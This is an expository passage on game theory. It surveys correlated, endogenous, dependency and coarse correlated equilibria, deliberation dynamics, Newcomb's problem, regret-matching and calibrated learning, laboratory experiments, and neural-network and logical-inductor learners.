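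Suppose Cara, who is following the reasoning, must bet on whether they will collide. If Cara keeps separate counts for Ann and Bob, the probability of a collision approaches 1/2. If Cara counts combinations, starting with a weight of 1 on each of the four, then after 20 rounds north–north and south–south each have a probability of 11/24, and Cara's probability of a collision is 11/12. Nobody has received a signal, so the correlation comes entirely from the deliberation.

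Vanderschraaf's *endogenous correlated equilibrium* allows for beliefs like Cara's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* defines it as a set of beliefs, one for each player about the others, such that any act the others think a player might perform is best given that player's own beliefs. Players needn't think that their opponents act independently, and two players may disagree about a third. If everyone's beliefs are common knowledge, then rationality is common knowledge exactly when the beliefs have this form. If the players also think their opponents act independently, and agree about what each other player will do, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

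In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, by contrast, a player's own act gives information about the others' acts, even when there are only two players. An endogenous correlated equilibrium between two players is always a Nash equilibrium, because each has only one opponent and so no combinations of opponents' acts to count. The 1/3 lottery in Chicken therefore isn't endogenous. Cara's forecast also doesn't describe an equilibrium in Aumann's sense. If Ann and Bob always chose the same side, Ann could infer from a suggestion to go north that Bob was going north too, and would go south. Ann and Bob miss this because they count acts and ignore their order. In *Learning to Take Turns*, Vanderschraaf and Skyrms extended the counting rule so that players can recognise such patterns.

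Vanderschraaf used Aumann's kind of correlation in a theory of convention. David Lewis had defined a convention as an equilibrium that people follow because of what they commonly know about each other, and had added the condition that nobody gains if one person departs from it. That excludes both pure equilibria of Chicken, since the player who yields gains if the other yields too. Vanderschraaf dropped the condition and let people's acts depend on circumstances. In an example from Herrmann and Skyrms, a phone call drops and the two people use who called first as the signal, so the original caller rings back and the other person waits.

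In 1995 Vanderschraaf also required of a convention that everyone want their intended act to be common knowledge. The caller wants this, but a player in Chicken whom the mediator has told to yield doesn't, because if the other player knew, they would be aggressive. So the 1/3 lottery doesn't meet the requirement. Vanderschraaf's later definition, which Skyrms adopts, requires common knowledge and a *strict* correlated equilibrium, in which anyone who disobeys a suggestion does worse. The lottery meets this definition. Vanderschraaf acknowledged that this account does more to explain why a convention lasts than how one begins.

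### Can deliberators predict themselves?

All these repairs assume that players have probabilities for what the others will do. Levi (1997), in *Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium*, took up Kadane and Larkey's doubt about where those probabilities should come from. It is an empirical question whether Column is rational or thinks that Row is. Row should use whatever evidence there is about how Column behaves, and no principle of rationality requires Row to conclude that Column is rational. Two rational players may therefore fail to reach any kind of equilibrium.

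This objection seems correct and applies to both Aumann and Skyrms. Aumann assumes common knowledge of rationality, Skyrms assumes common knowledge of the starting probabilities, and neither assumption follows from rationality alone. Kadane and Larkey did allow that one can study players who make special assumptions about each other, and both theorems are still valid as studies of that kind.

Levi also objected that people can't assign probabilities to their own options while deliberating about them. Without such probabilities, Skyrms's players have no state of indecision, and Aumann's common prior, which covers everyone's acts, can't represent the beliefs of someone who is still deciding.

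The main argument concerns bets, since Bayesians often measure a person's probability for an event by the most that person would pay for a bet on it. Suppose yielding is worth 4 to Row and aggression 3.5, and someone offers Row a bet that pays S if Row is aggressive. Row can buy the bet and then win it by being aggressive, which is worthwhile at any price below S − 0.5. Row would therefore pay up to 50% of a prize of 1, but up to 95% of a prize of 10. These percentages depend on the size of the prize, so they can't be Row's probability of being aggressive.

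James Joyce replied in 2002 that the argument relies on a faulty way of measuring belief, since a person can have a probability that betting prices fail to reveal. He also held that people's beliefs about their own decisions tend to be self-fulfilling and are necessary for deliberate action, though they don't help to justify the act. In the same year, Wlodek Rabinowicz rejected as unconvincing both the betting argument and the further objection that probabilities for one's own options would be useless in choosing. Alan Hájek reviewed the main arguments in 2016 and rejected them too, concluding that deliberation "welcomes" prediction.

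The replies seem right about betting. Someone who is 90% sure they will order the fish doesn't obviously lose that opinion on opening the menu. But Skyrms needs more than the existence of these probabilities, since they affect where deliberation ends. The counting rule may help, because in a two-player game it requires only Row's forecast of Column and Column's forecast of Row. Row has to know Column's opinion about what Row will do, but needn't share it. Harper reports that Skyrms liked the inductive rules partly because they allow Aumann's reading of a mixed equilibrium, in which the probabilities are other people's beliefs.

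### Evidential deliberators

Skyrms's players are causal decision theorists, who don't treat their own choice as evidence about the other player. Before turning to games, Skyrms had used Newcomb's problem to ask what would happen to a deliberator who did treat their choice as evidence. In this problem, an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and a transparent box contains $1,000. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

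Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives an example in which the agent's probability of getting the million is 0.9 if they take one box and 0.1 if they take both. Taking one box then has an evidential value of $900,000, and taking both has a value of 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the contents are already fixed and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the one.

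Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that a thoughtful evidential decision theorist would also take both boxes. The predictor must be responding to something that shapes the agent's beliefs and desires, so once the agent knows them, the choice gives no further evidence about what is in the box. Philosophers call this the "metatickle" defence, by analogy with a physical tickle that would tell the agent what the predictor had done.

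Skyrms put this argument into the model. Let g be the probability of the million given one box minus its probability given two. The expected payoff from taking one box is higher by $1,000,000g − $1,000, so the two options are equal when g = 0.001. Skyrms assumed that g is large while the agent is undecided and shrinks continuously to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. An undecided agent therefore moves towards one box. As the agent gets close to certain of taking one box, g falls to 0.001, the options become equally good and deliberation stops, leaving the agent, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". For example, if g = 3.2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking both boxes, the agent gets stuck at p ≈ 0.0003. Only an agent who starts with p above about 0.9997 becomes certain of taking both.

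Eells answered with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to decide. Huttegger objects that this adds a new attitude to evidential decision theory, and that it isn't clear why urgency should favour taking both boxes over taking one.

Huttegger changes a different assumption by letting g shrink towards zero for as long as the agent deliberates. In Skyrms's model, g depends on how certain the agent is, so it stops shrinking when the agent stops moving, even though the choice is still evidence about the box and the agent still has something to learn. Under Huttegger's change, the agent may move towards taking one box at first, but it turns around once g falls below 0.001 and eventually becomes certain of taking both. This holds for a broad class of rules, provided that deliberation always favours the option with the higher current value and g keeps shrinking.

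The probability of taking both boxes may soon stop falling but take very long to recover. Suppose g starts at 0.8 and halves each round, the agent starts at even odds, and the two conditional probabilities always add up to 1. Under the Darwin rule, the probability of taking both boxes falls to about 2% in ten rounds and then starts to rise. But taking both boxes now adds at most $1,000 to an expected payoff of about $500,000, so the odds grow by only 0.2% a round and take roughly 1,900 more rounds to get back to even. Skyrms's computer deliberators stop when the remaining gains are small, so one might well stop before then.

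Huttegger also doesn't think that g always reaches zero. The predictor may know something about how the agent decides that the agent can't discover by introspection. Lewis had complained that the defence works only for agents with full self-knowledge. Huttegger accepts a limit of this kind but argues that agents without full self-knowledge are in an odd position, since they expect something other than their beliefs, desires and decision rule to influence what they do. Such an influence would, however, naturally explain how a predictor could be so reliable.

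### Equilibrium for people who think alike

Players who keep treating their own acts as evidence about each other need a different kind of equilibrium. Spohn (2007) proposed one in *Dependency Equilibria* to make cooperation rational in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus develop the idea in a longer paper of the same title. A dependency equilibrium is a joint distribution in which every act with positive probability is best for the player when each act is evaluated using probabilities conditional on that act, whereas Aumann's players use the same probabilities to compare all their acts.

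Suppose players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. For any x between 0 and 1, there is a dependency equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability x. A cooperator expects the other to cooperate with probability (1 + x)/2, and a defector expects it with probability x/2. The expected payoff is 2(1 + x)/2 = 1 + x for cooperating and 3x/2 + (1 − x/2) = 1 + x for defecting, so neither act is better. At x = 1 both players are certain to cooperate, whereas only mutual defection satisfies Aumann's inequality.

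Spohn and colleagues prove, more generally, that any outcome at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. But the concept also admits very bad outcomes. If Ann and Bob in the corridor are certain that they will choose the same side, whichever it is, then north and south are both worth 0 to each of them, so walking into each other forever is a dependency equilibrium. Dependency equilibria are also harder to compute. Portakal and Sturmfels note that they require nonlinear equations even with two players, whereas Aumann's conditions are linear.

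To show how players might arrive at such equilibria, Spohn and colleagues adapt Skyrms's deliberation, including the index of caution. Their process may never come to rest, but if it does, the players' beliefs form a dependency equilibrium. Two of their rules adjust each player's acts separately and can gradually destroy the correlation. A third raises the probability of whole combinations of acts, as if players kept a record of what everyone, including themselves, did together. "Why be content with a partial statistic when a full one is available?" they ask. The question is fair in the case of Ann and Bob, because a full record would show them that they always collide.

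The usual objection is that these players believe in magic, as if cooperating could make the other person cooperate. Spohn and colleagues answer that the correlation can come from a common cause. Two criminals with a long joint career may have come to think alike, and still do when the police put them in separate cells. A causal decision theorist can accept this explanation and still defect. Spohn and colleagues say they needn't take sides between causal and evidential decision theory, yet their equilibrium uses the evidential rule. If Huttegger's argument carries over to games, prisoners who fully understood their own reasons would no longer learn anything about each other from their own choices, and their only equilibrium would be mutual defection.

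## Reaching correlated equilibrium by learning: people, programs and AI agents

Levi objected that Row should forecast Column's act from evidence about how Column behaves. Row can do that if the two play the same game many times. Much of the later work on reaching equilibrium studies this kind of learning over repeated play rather than deliberation before a single choice.

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is an older counterpart of Skyrms's counting rule that counts real rounds instead of imagined ones. Players treat the frequencies of each other's past acts as probabilities and choose the act that is best given those probabilities. Julia Robinson proved that the frequencies approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which they never settle. Each player has three acts, numbered 1 to 3. Row gets 1 if the acts match,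 Column gets 1 if Column's number is the next one up from Row's (1 follows 3), and all other payoffs are 0. Column moves to the next number, Row follows, and they cycle in this way through the six cells that contain a 1, staying longer and longer in each. Foster and Vohra (1997) point out in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* that the frequencies don't approach a correlated equilibrium either.

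### Regret

Suppose Row looks back over the past rounds and considers one change: whenever Row did j, do q instead, with Column's acts left as they were. Let f(j,k) be the fraction of rounds in which Row did j and Column did k. The change would have raised Row's average payoff by

D(j,q) = Σₖ [h(q,k) − h(j,k)] · f(j,k).

Row's regret for doing j instead of q is D(j,q), or zero if D(j,q) is negative. Computer scientists call this internal or swap regret.

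In three rounds of Chicken, each outcome except 0,0 might occur once. Row then yields twice and earns 6 + 2 = 8. Being aggressive in those rounds would have earned 7 + 0 = 7. In the remaining round Row is aggressive and earns 7, and yielding would have earned 6. So Row has no regrets, and by symmetry neither does Column. The formula for D is the left-hand side of Aumann's inequality with the sign reversed and frequencies in place of probabilities. The players therefore have no regrets exactly when the frequencies of play form a correlated equilibrium, which here is the 1/3 lottery.

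In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) turned this into a way of playing that they named regret matching. After each round, a player either repeats their last act or switches, and the probability of switching to another act is proportional to the regret for not having used it. If everyone does this, then with probability one the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. Players need to know only their own payoffs and what everyone has done. They don't need a common prior or a belief that anyone is rational. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell modified the rule for players who know only their own acts and the payoffs they have received. These players use the rounds in which they chose another act to estimate what it would have earned.

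The rule always leaves some chance of staying put. Without that chance, if Ann and Bob collided in the corridor, both would switch sides whenever they felt regret, and they would go on colliding. Suppose instead that each switches with a probability equal to a quarter of their regret. After the first collision each has a regret of 1, so there is a 3/8 chance that exactly one of them moves. If that happens, neither regrets their latest choice, and they pass each other from then on.

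Play can approach the *set* of correlated equilibria without approaching any particular one. After the three rounds of Chicken, both players would repeat their last acts, because neither has any regret. If Row was aggressive in the third round, Row stays aggressive and Column keeps yielding, so the frequencies move away from the 1/3 lottery towards a pure Nash equilibrium. Regret-matching players can't settle on the 1/3 lottery, because close to it neither would have any regret, and so neither would make the changes of act that the lottery requires.

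### Calibrated forecasts

Foster and Vohra had earlier proved that calibrated forecasting also leads to correlated equilibrium. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. If each player makes calibrated forecasts of the other's acts and takes the best act given the forecast, the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

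This holds because yielding was a best reply to Row's forecast in every round where Row yielded, so it was also a best reply to the average of those forecasts. Because the forecasts are calibrated, this average matches how often Column yielded in those rounds. Yielding was therefore a best reply to what Column did when Row yielded, as Aumann's inequality requires. Aumann's proof and Skyrms's ratifiability lemma use the same averaging step, with pieces of private information in place of forecasts.

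The proof assumes that players break ties in a fixed way. Otherwise, in matching pennies, each player could forecast a 50% chance of the other showing heads in every round. Both would then be indifferent, and both could show heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Their forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but the same player would win every round.

No deterministic forecasting method is calibrated against every possible opponent, but Foster and Vohra give a randomised one that is. They also show that in almost every game, any correlated equilibrium can be the limit for some pair of calibrated forecasters. So calibration alone, like Aumann's theorem, doesn't narrow down which equilibrium to expect.

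They offer their result as an alternative proof of that theorem. A Bayesian always expects their own forecasts to be calibrated, so players with a common prior will expect everyone's forecasts to be calibrated, and therefore expect to reach a correlated equilibrium. This version still needs the common prior. The result about the randomised method seems more valuable, because it allows players to become calibrated without agreeing on anything beforehand.

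But none of these theorems vindicates deliberation before a single choice, because they are about frequencies over many rounds. The players' acts become correlated because everyone has seen the same history, which replaces the mediator. Two people who meet once have no such history. The learners also ignore the effect of their acts on what others learn, whereas a patient Row might be aggressive for a while to teach Column to yield. Repeated play could, however, give Skyrms's model a source for its starting probabilities, including the reputation for stubbornness that decides who yields in Chicken.

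### Why Nash equilibrium is harder to learn

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that no uncoupled rule always leads to a Nash equilibrium. A rule is *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs.

One of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples has three players with two acts each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone uses each act with probability 1/2. Player 1 might drift to 0.51. If player 3's payoffs were slightly different, 0.51 would be player 1's equilibrium probability, and the other two would still be at 1/2. A rule that worked for that game would have to leave player 1 at 0.51. But an uncoupled rule can't respond to player 3's payoffs, so it must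 leave player 1 at 0.51 in the original game too. The same holds for the other players, so nobody corrects their own drift. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that the equilibrium can't be stable in the way reliable convergence requires.

The proof covers smooth adjustment in continuous time, where players respond only to the current strategies. Some uncoupled rules reach Nash equilibrium in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games. Others stay near an equilibrium most of the time but repeatedly move away from it.

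The theorem also bears on Skyrms's deliberators. They use their knowledge of each other's payoffs only to work out each other's current probabilities, and then each adjusts according to their own payoffs. The continuous-time version of the Darwin rule, known as the replicator dynamic, is therefore uncoupled, and even a cleverer uncoupled rule couldn't prevent the kind of circling seen in matching pennies in every game. Where the replicator dynamic ends up is still an open problem. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved the conjecture that its long-run resting regions match one-to-one with a game's "sink equilibria", which are groups of outcomes that players can't leave if they change their acts one at a time and only when the change benefits the player making it.

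Giving players shared information can bring their play closer to Nash equilibrium. Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* describes a process in which all players respond to a single public forecast, and the frequencies of play approach mixtures of Nash equilibria. An outside observer of Skyrms's deliberators could expect the same kind of mixture because these players, too, rely on information known to all of them.

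### Committing before the lottery

A player can also ask a less demanding question about the past, namely whether some *fixed* act, used in every round, would have done better. If the answer is no for everyone, the frequencies form a coarse correlated equilibrium. This condition is easier to learn to satisfy, and in *Quasi-Conventions* Skyrms asked whether social conventions could rest on it. Here is one of the games used there, which comes from Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta:

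| | Column does X | Column does Y | Column does Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row does A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Row does B** | 1, 4 | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row does C** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 5 |

The only Nash equilibrium is A with X, which gives each player 3. If the players instead use a fair coin to choose between B with Y and C with Z, each expects 3.5. A player who refused in advance and picked a fixed act, while the other followed the coin, would expect at most 2.5, so each does best to agree to follow the coin if the other does.

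If the coin picks C for Row, Row has a reason not to follow it, because Row knows that Column will do Z, and A would then give Row 4 instead of 2. A is better than C for Row whatever Column does, and X is likewise better than Y for Column. So the arrangement requires each player, half the time, to do something that no rational player would do in a single game. This shows up in swap regret but not in the less demanding kind. Over two rounds, one with each result, Row earns 7. Row would have earned 5 by doing A in both rounds, but 9 by replacing only C with A.

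Skyrms borrows John Rawls's phrase "strains of commitment" for this problem, and mentions Aesop's mice, who might draw lots to decide which of them will bell the cat, only for the chosen mouse not to do it. The philosopher Edward McClennen held that rational people choose a plan and stick to it, and for such people a coarse correlated equilibrium would be good enough. Skyrms disagrees, because approximately Bayesian people keep a commitment only if doing so maximises expected utility. They would abandon these arrangements unless they were playing a larger game in which they had future dealings to protect.

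Skyrms says programs are different from people because "they just do what they are programmed to do". That is true when the designer has fixed the program's choices in advance. But a program that recalculates after receiving its instruction, as Skyrms's deliberators would, has the same incentive to deviate from it as a person.

The wider choice of equilibria includes worse ones as well as better ones, which also limits how much programs can gain from it. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) considers games that have many players and a short description, such as a road network in which travel times depend on traffic. Writing out the full payoff table for such a game would take exponentially long. The paper proves that finding a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one is NP-hard in these games, so no fast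 method can do it in general unless a large class of apparently intractable problems can also be solved quickly. A similar result holds for correlated equilibria.

The proof starts with a game in which it is hard to tell whether any outcome reaches a given total payoff. Barman and Ligett give every player the option of opting out, and choose payoffs that make "everyone opts out" the worst equilibrium. A better equilibrium exists only if some outcome of the original game reaches the target, so finding out whether a better equilibrium exists would also show whether the target can be reached. This is a worst-case result. Linear programming quickly finds the best correlated equilibrium in a game as small as Chicken, and Barman and Ligett give a fast method for approximating it in games where each player's payoff depends only on their own act and a simple summary of everyone's acts.

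### Do people follow a mediator?

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tested a mediator in the laboratory. In their version of Chicken, players get 39 each if both yield and 3 each if both are aggressive. Otherwise the aggressive player gets 48 and the other gets 9. A quarter of the time, the mediator told both players to yield, and the rest of the time it told only one to yield. If both obey, each earns about 31 on average, compared with 28.5 from tossing a coin between the pure equilibria. Subjects followed roughly 80% of the suggestions. They followed more when they played against robots they knew would always obey, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Cason and Sharma conclude that subjects had disobeyed because they were unsure what their partners expected, not out of concern for their partners' payoffs. This fits the theory well,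 since obeying is best only for a player who expects the other to obey.

In that experiment, though, people might have obeyed simply because the suggestions promised more money. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, separated the two explanations. They had 192 subjects play Chicken for 20 rounds with suggestions and 20 without, against changing opponents. Players got 7 each if both yielded and 0 each if neither did. Otherwise the aggressive player got 9 and the other got 3. Each subject saw one of four lotteries:

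| Lottery | Both yield | One yields | Neither yields | Payoff if all obey | Suggestions followed | Followed if players ignored them | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

In the "ignored" column, players are assumed to use the mixed Nash equilibrium instead. The first three lotteries are correlated equilibria. The fourth isn't, because a player who hears "yield" is almost sure that the other will yield, and would average 8 by being aggressive and about 6.6 by obeying. Subjects mostly followed the good lottery and the coin toss, and paid little attention to the other two.

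So coming from an equilibrium was necessary for people to follow a suggestion, but not sufficient. Following the bad lottery's suggestions is optimal for anyone who expects others to follow them, but subjects apparently didn't expect that. Even the good lottery raised payoffs only slightly, adding 0.05 of a possible 0.94 to the average of 5.39 that subjects earned without suggestions. Duffy and Feltovich found no significant differences in payoff among the four lotteries. Under the good lottery, players collided in 14% of games, though following its suggestions would have avoided every collision.

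People who keep the same partner may not need a mediator. Skyrms describes an experiment by Duffy, Lai and Lim in which fixed pairs played a coordination game like the one about the two restaurants. The pairs learned to ignore the suggestions and take turns, which earned them as much as following them would have.

The one experiment on coarse correlated equilibrium in Skyrms's survey gave the idea little support. Georgalos and colleagues let each subject either commit to a lottery carried out by a computer or choose an act personally. The lottery gave equal chances to A with X, B with Y and C with Z. With the payoffs in the table above, it has an expected payoff of 3.33, compared with 3 from the Nash equilibrium. A large majority chose for themselves and played the Nash equilibrium.

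Temptation after the draw can't explain this, because the computer would have held committed players to the suggestions. But committing was risky, since a committed Row averages only 1.67 if Column does X whatever the suggestion. And on Skyrms's account of the design, players who hadn't committed saw their own suggestion before choosing. Against a committed partner, they could average 4 by obeying the first two suggestions and doing A instead of C. The definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium only rules out gains from acts chosen *before* the draw, so the experiment was a harder test than the theory requires.

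### Neural networks and logical inductors

In *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, a student dissertation, Sampat (2026) trained pairs of neural networks on many different games with a mediator, each network adjusting itself to reduce its own regret. Those trained to reduce ordinary regret learned to ignore the mediator's signals and play Nash equilibria, while those trained to reduce swap regret learned to act on the signals, and did so in coordination games they hadn't met before. This difference doesn't follow from the theory, since players who ignore a mediator and play a Nash equilibrium have no swap regret either. But it does suggest that whether a program uses a mediator depends a good deal on its training objective.

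Sampat also tried to influence which equilibrium the networks would choose. In a Stag Hunt, two players can cooperate for a large payoff or settle for a smaller, safer one. After practice on about two million such games, the networks cooperated in 99.5% of test cases where cooperation had the higher payoff but was riskier. They lost this habit after further training on three million random games. Starting expectations matter a lot in Skyrms's model, and here experience instilled them only temporarily.

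A logical inductor is a program that comes closer to deliberation, because it learns by calculating. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and improves the probabilities as it computes for longer. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market, and sets them so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The statements can be about what another program will output, so two logical inductors can forecast each other's acts in a game.

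In *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, Alex Appel argued that inductors of similar strength that play the same game repeatedly will approach correlated equilibria. The proof adapts Foster and Vohra's. Logical inductors become calibrated in the long run, so if each takes the act that looks best to it, their averaging argument applies.

Appel notes two complications. The first arises when one inductor is much stronger than the other. Suppose the weaker one wins matching pennies by showing a different side from its opponent, and the stronger one predicts it perfectly except on the rare occasions when the weaker one experiments at random. Suppose also that the weaker one gets slightly more from losing with heads than from losing with tails. It learns that it almost always loses whichever side it shows, so it shows heads nearly every time, and so does its opponent. This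 isn't a correlated equilibrium, because the weaker one would win by showing tails against an opponent who is showing heads.

The weaker inductor fails Aumann's standard because it reasons evidentially, judging each act by what the opponent is likely to do *given* that act. Appel therefore has to assume that, in the long run, an inductor's own move gives it no evidence about the other's. A reader asked whether anyone had proved this for any interesting case, such as two identical players. The lack of a proof is a serious gap because a program playing against its own copy has very strong reason to treat its move as evidence of the copy's.

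The other complication is that every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the inductors might just be learning to play Nash. Appel doubts this and describes two inductors playing Chicken. A rich trader in one inductor drives down the estimated value of yielding on even-numbered days, and a similar trader in the other does the same on odd-numbered days. Each inductor learns to yield on the days when the other is aggressive, and the pattern probably survives after the traders run out of money. Appel considers this account plausible but doesn't prove it. The inductors end up taking turns, and the long-run frequencies of their play are an even mixture of the two pure Nash equilibria, so the example doesn't show that logical inductors would ever reach something like the 1/3 lottery.
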